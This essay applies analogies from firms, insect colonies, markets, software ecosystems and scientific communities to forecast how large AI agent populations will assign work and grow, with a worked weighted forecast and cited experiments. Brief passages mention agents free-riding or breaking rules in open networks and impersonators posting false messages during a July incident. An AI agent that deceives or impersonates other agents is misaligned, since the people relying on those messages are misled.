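How far each analogue applies depends mostly on who owns the agents, so it helps to compare two populations. In one, a company runs 1,000 copies of a model on a single project, rewards them for the shared result, and can stop or replace any of them. In the other, thousands of people and companies deploy their own agents on an open network. These agents run on a handful of models, meet on public platforms, and can change their names at will.

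The table gives each analogue's ratings on the eight structural features. In cells with two ratings, the first is for the company's project and the second is for the open network. A single rating applies to both.

| Feature | Firms | Insect colonies | Microbial communities | Markets | Software ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Match / mismatch | Match / mismatch | Mismatch / match | Mismatch / match | Mismatch / match |
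| Scoring | Partial | Match / mismatch | Mismatch / match | Mismatch / match | Partial |
| Copies or diverse members | Mismatch / partial | Partial | Mismatch / partial | Mismatch / partial | Match |
| Cost of communication | Partial / mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch / match | Partial |
| Memory | Partial | Match / partial | Mismatch / partial | Mismatch / partial | Match |
| Cost of adding a member | Mismatch | Partial | Match | Partial / match | Match |
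| What selects or alters members | Partial / mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch / partial | Mismatch / match | Match |
| Identity and agreements | Match / mismatch | Partial / mismatch | Mismatch / match | Match / partial | Partial / match |

These ratings are judgments, and some are debatable. For example, an ant colony has no principal, but it matches the company's project because its workers mostly serve one common interest, which affects how they organize much as having a principal would.

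### Why the ratings change

Ownership changes the entries in 25 of the table's 40 cells, including every row for markets but only two rows for software ecosystems. The comparison with software is therefore the safest one for a forecaster who doesn't yet know who will own the agents.

A single company wants one result and can reward all its agents for it. In an open network, each principal cares about their own agent's result, just as buyers and sellers each care about their own. Bacteria also multiply according to their own success, so markets and microbes both match an open network on the first two features.

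A company can also give every agent a fixed name and shut down any that break a rule. Bariach and Law illustrate what can happen without such control. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten keep going and return with a catch. If nobody fines the ten or remembers what they did, fewer captains may turn back next time. An open network has the same problem, as do bacteria that live among cheats. Markets match an open network only partly because they rely on courts, while an open network has at best a few platforms that can exclude an agent.

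Sending a message takes few resources in either population, but an agent in the open network also has to decide whether to believe what it reads. Buyers face the same decision about sellers' claims, while colleagues in a firm can more often trust each other's reports.

The company pays for each agent it adds, but in the open network every owner pays for their own, so nobody has much reason to limit the total. Klein and Wieczorek predict that in a mature network of this kind, the cost of coordination per task will stay roughly constant as the network grows. The prediction would fail if each new agent needed more checking than its work was worth.

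The other changes are smaller. An open network is somewhat more varied than a set of copies, and its knowledge is spread over many records with different owners. Its members change when owners drop agents or copy a useful skill, whereas a company can replace the model behind all its agents at once.

For a forecast of who assigns work, the most important rows are principals and agreements, and firms match the company's project on both. Software matches the project on four rows and firms match it only on these two, but nothing in a package registry corresponds to giving someone a task.

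### Where the analogues agree and conflict

All five analogues suggest that members of a population will specialize, that a few will have much more influence than the rest, and that some failures will spread through the group. These predictions are vague enough to fit almost any large system, so the agreement is not very impressive. The predictions become useful when a forecaster makes them more specific, for instance by predicting how long an agent keeps its role.

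The evidence favors short-lived roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports that groups of eight agents used 5,006 different names for their roles and seldom settled into fixed positions. The count probably overstates the variety, since two names can describe the same work.

Unequal influence also appears among identical agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 copies of a model and recorded which statements the agents chose to build on. Statements that had already drawn responses tended to draw more. They modeled the chance of choosing a statement as proportional to its number of responses raised to a power *β*. If one statement has eight responses and another has two, the first gets the next response half the time when *β* is 0 and 80 percent of the time when *β* is 1. Ants choose between trails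 in a similar way, so an early lead can grow in both systems even if the leader has no special ability.

The analogues conflict on three other matters:

| Analogue | Who assigns work | What limits size | What happens to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Managers | Managers' attention and loss of control | Managers can dismiss them |
| Insect colonies | Nobody; workers respond to what is nearby | Coordination sets no clear limit | Other workers police them |
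| Microbial communities | Nobody | The food supply | Some persist alongside producers |
| Markets | Buyers | Demand | Courts or platforms can exclude them |
| Software ecosystems | Contributors choose their own tasks | Very little, since copies are almost free | Users who give nothing back do little harm |

Central assignment is more likely where one principal can enforce its decisions. A company has little reason to worry about agents that use shared work without contributing, because it pays for all of them. But in an open network, such agents can discourage others from contributing.

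The dispute over size is harder to settle because a group can keep growing after extra members stop being useful. In one of Dochkina's tests, groups of 64 agents scored 0.964 for quality, while groups of 256 scored 0.967 and cost 4.6 times as much. About 45 percent of the agents in the larger groups did nothing. The tasks were easy and the smaller groups' scores were already close to the maximum of 1, so the test could not have shown much improvement.

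Venkatesh and Cui give a reason to expect limits on harder work. As groups and discussions grew, agents became less likely to combine separate lines of reasoning. For every 100 steps that opened or extended a line, agents combined lines 21 times in small groups with short discussions and 7 times in the largest. The researchers then added a rule that made agents combine their work when too many lines were open, and success rates rose by 2 to 12 percent. A limit on group size may therefore depend on how the group works.

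### A worked forecast

Of the points on which the analogues conflict, central assignment of tasks has the clearest consequences, so it makes a good forecasting question. If one company runs 1,000 agents on a project, will the 50 agents (5 percent) that assign the most tasks make more than half of all assignments?

The answer depends on what counts as an assignment. Suppose nearly all agents choose their own tasks and only 40 give tasks to others. If self-chosen tasks don't count, those 40 make every assignment, and the answer is yes even though the group works like an ant colony. A sensible rule is to count a self-chosen task as one the agent assigned to itself, and to leave out tasks that people or a fixed program assign.

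Even a strict hierarchy doesn't guarantee a yes. Suppose one agent is at the top and each of the other 999 gets one assignment from its supervisor. If every supervisor directs five agents, the busiest 50 supervisors issue 250 assignments, or 25 percent of the total. With ten agents each, they issue almost exactly half, and with twenty each, they issue all of them. The comparison with firms therefore supports a yes only if supervisors direct more than about ten agents each.

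The next table combines the analogues by multiplying each one's probability of a yes by its weight and adding the results. All the weights and probabilities are invented to show the method. The same question is worth asking about 1,000 agents with many principals, but the analogues would need different weights.

| Analogue | Probability of yes | Weight, one company | Contribution | Weight, many principals | Contribution |
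|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.360 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Software ecosystems | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Insect colonies | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Markets | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| Microbial communities | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.545 | 1.00 | 0.365 |

The forecast is about 0.55 for one company and 0.37 for many principals. Firms get the most weight in the one-company case because the company can appoint lead agents and make the others follow them. Markets get the most weight in the many-principal case because a principal can refuse any task that another principal's agent proposes.

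Small changes to the inputs can move the first forecast to the other side of one half:

| Change to the one-company forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.545 |
| Firms' probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.410 |
| Software's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.465 |
| 0.15 of the weight moves from firms to colonies | 0.440 |
| All five analogues get equal weight | 0.380 |
| Microbes' probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.565 |

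The probability for software is the most doubtful. Packages depend heavily on a few others, but dependence isn't the same as assignment, and someone who takes that difference seriously could easily choose 0.3. There is little point in arguing about microbes.

When agents have many principals, the forecast depends most on markets. Klein and Wieczorek expect small specialist agents to work alongside thin "orchestrators". If a few orchestrators routed most of the work, the probability for markets might be 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would raise the forecast from 0.365 to 0.5.

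Experiments give some help with the one-company question, but their results conflict. Venkatesh and Cui found that the most active tenth of agents did 21 percent of the work in groups of 32 and 29 percent in groups of 512, although another passage in their paper implies about 34 percent for large groups. If assignments were spread like this, the busiest twentieth of agents would issue far less than half of them. But the figures measure effort, and a lead agent can issue hundreds of assignments while doing little of the work. The models were also small and old.

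Dochkina's results favor answering yes. The hierarchies that agents formed by themselves had at most about two layers, even in groups of 64. If 1,000 agents had two layers of supervisors, each supervisor would have to direct about 31 agents (31 + 31² = 992), well above the ten needed. The support is weak because Dochkina measured how agents depended on one another's work, and an agent can depend on another without taking orders from it.

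### Scoring the forecast and revising the weights

Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, a forecast of 0.55 scores 0.2025 if the answer is yes (0.45²) and 0.3025 if it is no (0.55²).

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.55 and reports it expects a score of 0.2475. Reporting 0.9 to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.37 (0.55 × 0.1² + 0.45 × 0.9²). But 0.2475 is barely better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 always scores, so one project can't show whether the method works.

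Twenty projects would be more informative. If the answer were yes for 11 of them, a forecaster who said 0.55 every time would have an average squared error of 0.2475, compared with 0.31 for one who relied on firms alone and said 0.8, and 0.45 for one who relied on colonies and said 0.1. If the answer were yes for 16, the forecaster who relied on firms would do best, with 0.16 against 0.2225 for the combined forecast. Combining analogues protects against relying on a very bad one, but it can be less accurate than using the best one alone.

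Results can also change the weights. If a forecaster treats each weight as the chance that the analogue is the right model for such projects, one yes raises the weight for firms from 0.45 to 0.66 (0.360/0.545) and the forecast for the next project to 0.72. One no lowers the weight to 0.20 and the next forecast to about 0.34. These jumps are too large for a single result. They come from assuming that exactly one analogue is right, when a real project may resemble a firm in some respects and a colony in others.

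A more basic objection is that weights can't replace a causal model. In the discussion below *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim grants only that weights are better than nothing, and another participant warns against treating strongly correlated models as separate. The example above has this problem, because colonies and microbes both get 0.1 for nearly the same reason, which is that no ant or bacterium can hold a plan for the whole group.

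A causal version might start with whether the company appoints lead agents. Suppose the chance of that is 0.6, and the chance of a yes is 0.8 with leads and 0.15 without them. The forecast is then 0.54 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15), almost the same as before. These numbers are invented too, but the forecast now depends on something an observer can check on the first day, unlike the claim that the project is "45 percent firm." If the company has appointed leads, the forecast rises to 0.8, and otherwise it falls to 0.15. The analogues can still help estimate these two conditional probabilities.

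### Tribes and scientific communities

The five analogues leave out some human groups that are neither firms nor markets. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents in OpenAI's unplanned group formed a tribe. Morris distinguishes a tribe, whose members share a culture, from a swarm, whose members react to their neighbors. Humans developed shared culture in three steps. First, they imitated their peers, which created norms. Then they copied prestigious people, which created ideals and a willingness to sacrifice. Finally, they preserved the ways of the past, which created institutions.

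Morris finds all three in the July incident, citing the agents' shared commands, their sacrifices for the group and the identity badges they created after impersonators began posting false messages. The comparison suggests that agents may follow an admired leader that no one appointed, a possibility the five analogues mostly leave out. It also gives forecasters reason to look for loyalty to the group and hostility to outsiders.

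The evidence for institutions is the weakest part. Human institutions last for generations, whereas the board's activity fell sharply within days. The sacrifices are also less striking than Morris suggests, because many of the agents had little to lose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the same agents as having built an organization, and the agents used the word "swarm". One event can fit all three labels, so a forecaster should say how the tribe analogue's predictions differ from the others'. If leaders in a tribe emerge through prestige but can't command much obedience, the probability of a yes under that analogue might be 0.4. Adding tribes with a weight of 0.15 and shrinking the other weights in proportion would lower the one-company forecast only from 0.545 to 0.523.

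Scientific communities may be a better addition, particularly for research projects. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) mainly argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries come from groups whose members think differently. Their example is the cause of peptic ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. Science encourages such persistence by giving outsized credit to people who disagree with everyone else and prove correct.

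Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to organize agents for research:

- A flat team debates or votes, mainly to catch errors.
- In a hierarchy, a lead agent splits a problem among specialists and combines their results, as the head of a laboratory does.
- In a scientific ecosystem, separate groups pursue competing ideas, publish finished results and test one another's claims.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had some features of an ecosystem. Its groups worked separately for some time before OpenAI's staff passed insights between them, which can keep an early success from drawing every group to the same idea. But the staff decided when to share insights and where to move agents, and no one can do that for science as a whole.

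The agents in that effort were also copies of one model. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that when a model criticizes its own work, the critic usually has the same gaps in its knowledge. They recommend varying the models' training data and design, and expect this to make errors much less similar. That may be too optimistic, since in tests, existing models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. But those tests mostly compared models of similar design, so they don't show how much a radically different design would help.

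The question in the worked forecast also can't distinguish some scientific communities from a company with a single chain of command. Suppose 1,000 agents form 50 independent laboratories of 20, each with a lead that assigns all the work. The 50 leads are exactly 5 percent of the population and issue every assignment, so the answer is yes, although nobody directs the whole population. To tell the two apart, the forecaster needs another question, such as whether any one agent's assignments reach more than half of the population, directly or through others.

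### Why not just run the experiment?

An obvious objection to forecasting from analogues is that researchers can study agents directly. Anyone with enough money can start a thousand agents and watch what they do, which a researcher can't do with firms. On this view, analogies were a substitute for data, and forecasters no longer need the substitute.

Dochkina's experiment shows how much direct tests can add. It covered more than 20,000 task runs with eight models and groups of up to 256 agents. Another model scored the quality of the answers from 0.25 to 1.

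| Arrangement | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns the roles | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents take turns, see all earlier work and choose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Agents choose their roles at the same time, knowing only past roles | 0.503 | Not reported |

Agents that took turns outperformed those with a coordinator by 14 percent in the larger groups, and those that chose simultaneously by 44 percent in the smaller groups. Someone reasoning from firms would probably have chosen the coordinator. The comparison with insects fits better than one might expect, because agents that take turns respond to finished work, as termites do, although termites don't wait for turns.

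The result may not hold for 1,000 agents. If they act one at a time and each turn takes a minute, a full round takes almost 17 hours. Dochkina also used artificial tasks and no human judges, so answers may have scored well because they looked good to a model.

The main reply to the objection is that agent populations don't last. OpenAI began training its Navier–Stokes model on August 28. The agents had a solution eight days later, and by then OpenAI had switched them to a further-trained version. Once researchers have studied such a population, its members are gone and the company may be using a different model. A finding about one model can also reverse in another. In another of Dochkina's tests, letting agents choose their own roles improved the work of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.5 percent compared with fixed roles, but made the work of GLM-5, a Chinese model, 9.6 percent worse.

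This reply is only partly convincing. Groups can keep working when their members change. Dochkina replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents in groups of 32, and quality recovered within one round. Rapid turnover also weakens the analogies, since firms and colonies owe much of their organization to members that stay for months or years.

Experiments are therefore best for forecasting features that depend on the model, such as how well agents delegate or how many others a lead can direct, because a company can measure these again after each update. Analogies to firms and markets, which have long records, are most useful for features that stay the same when the model changes, such as whether the agents have one principal or many, and rival owners' reasons to withhold information.

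A forecaster can include experiments as another source and reduce their weight as they age. Suppose the experiments suggest a probability of 0.3 for the one-company question. Giving them half the total weight lowers the forecast from 0.545 to 0.42. If the company has since replaced the model and the forecaster cuts the experiments' weight to 0.2, the forecast is about 0.50. A new run with the current model would justify raising that weight again.
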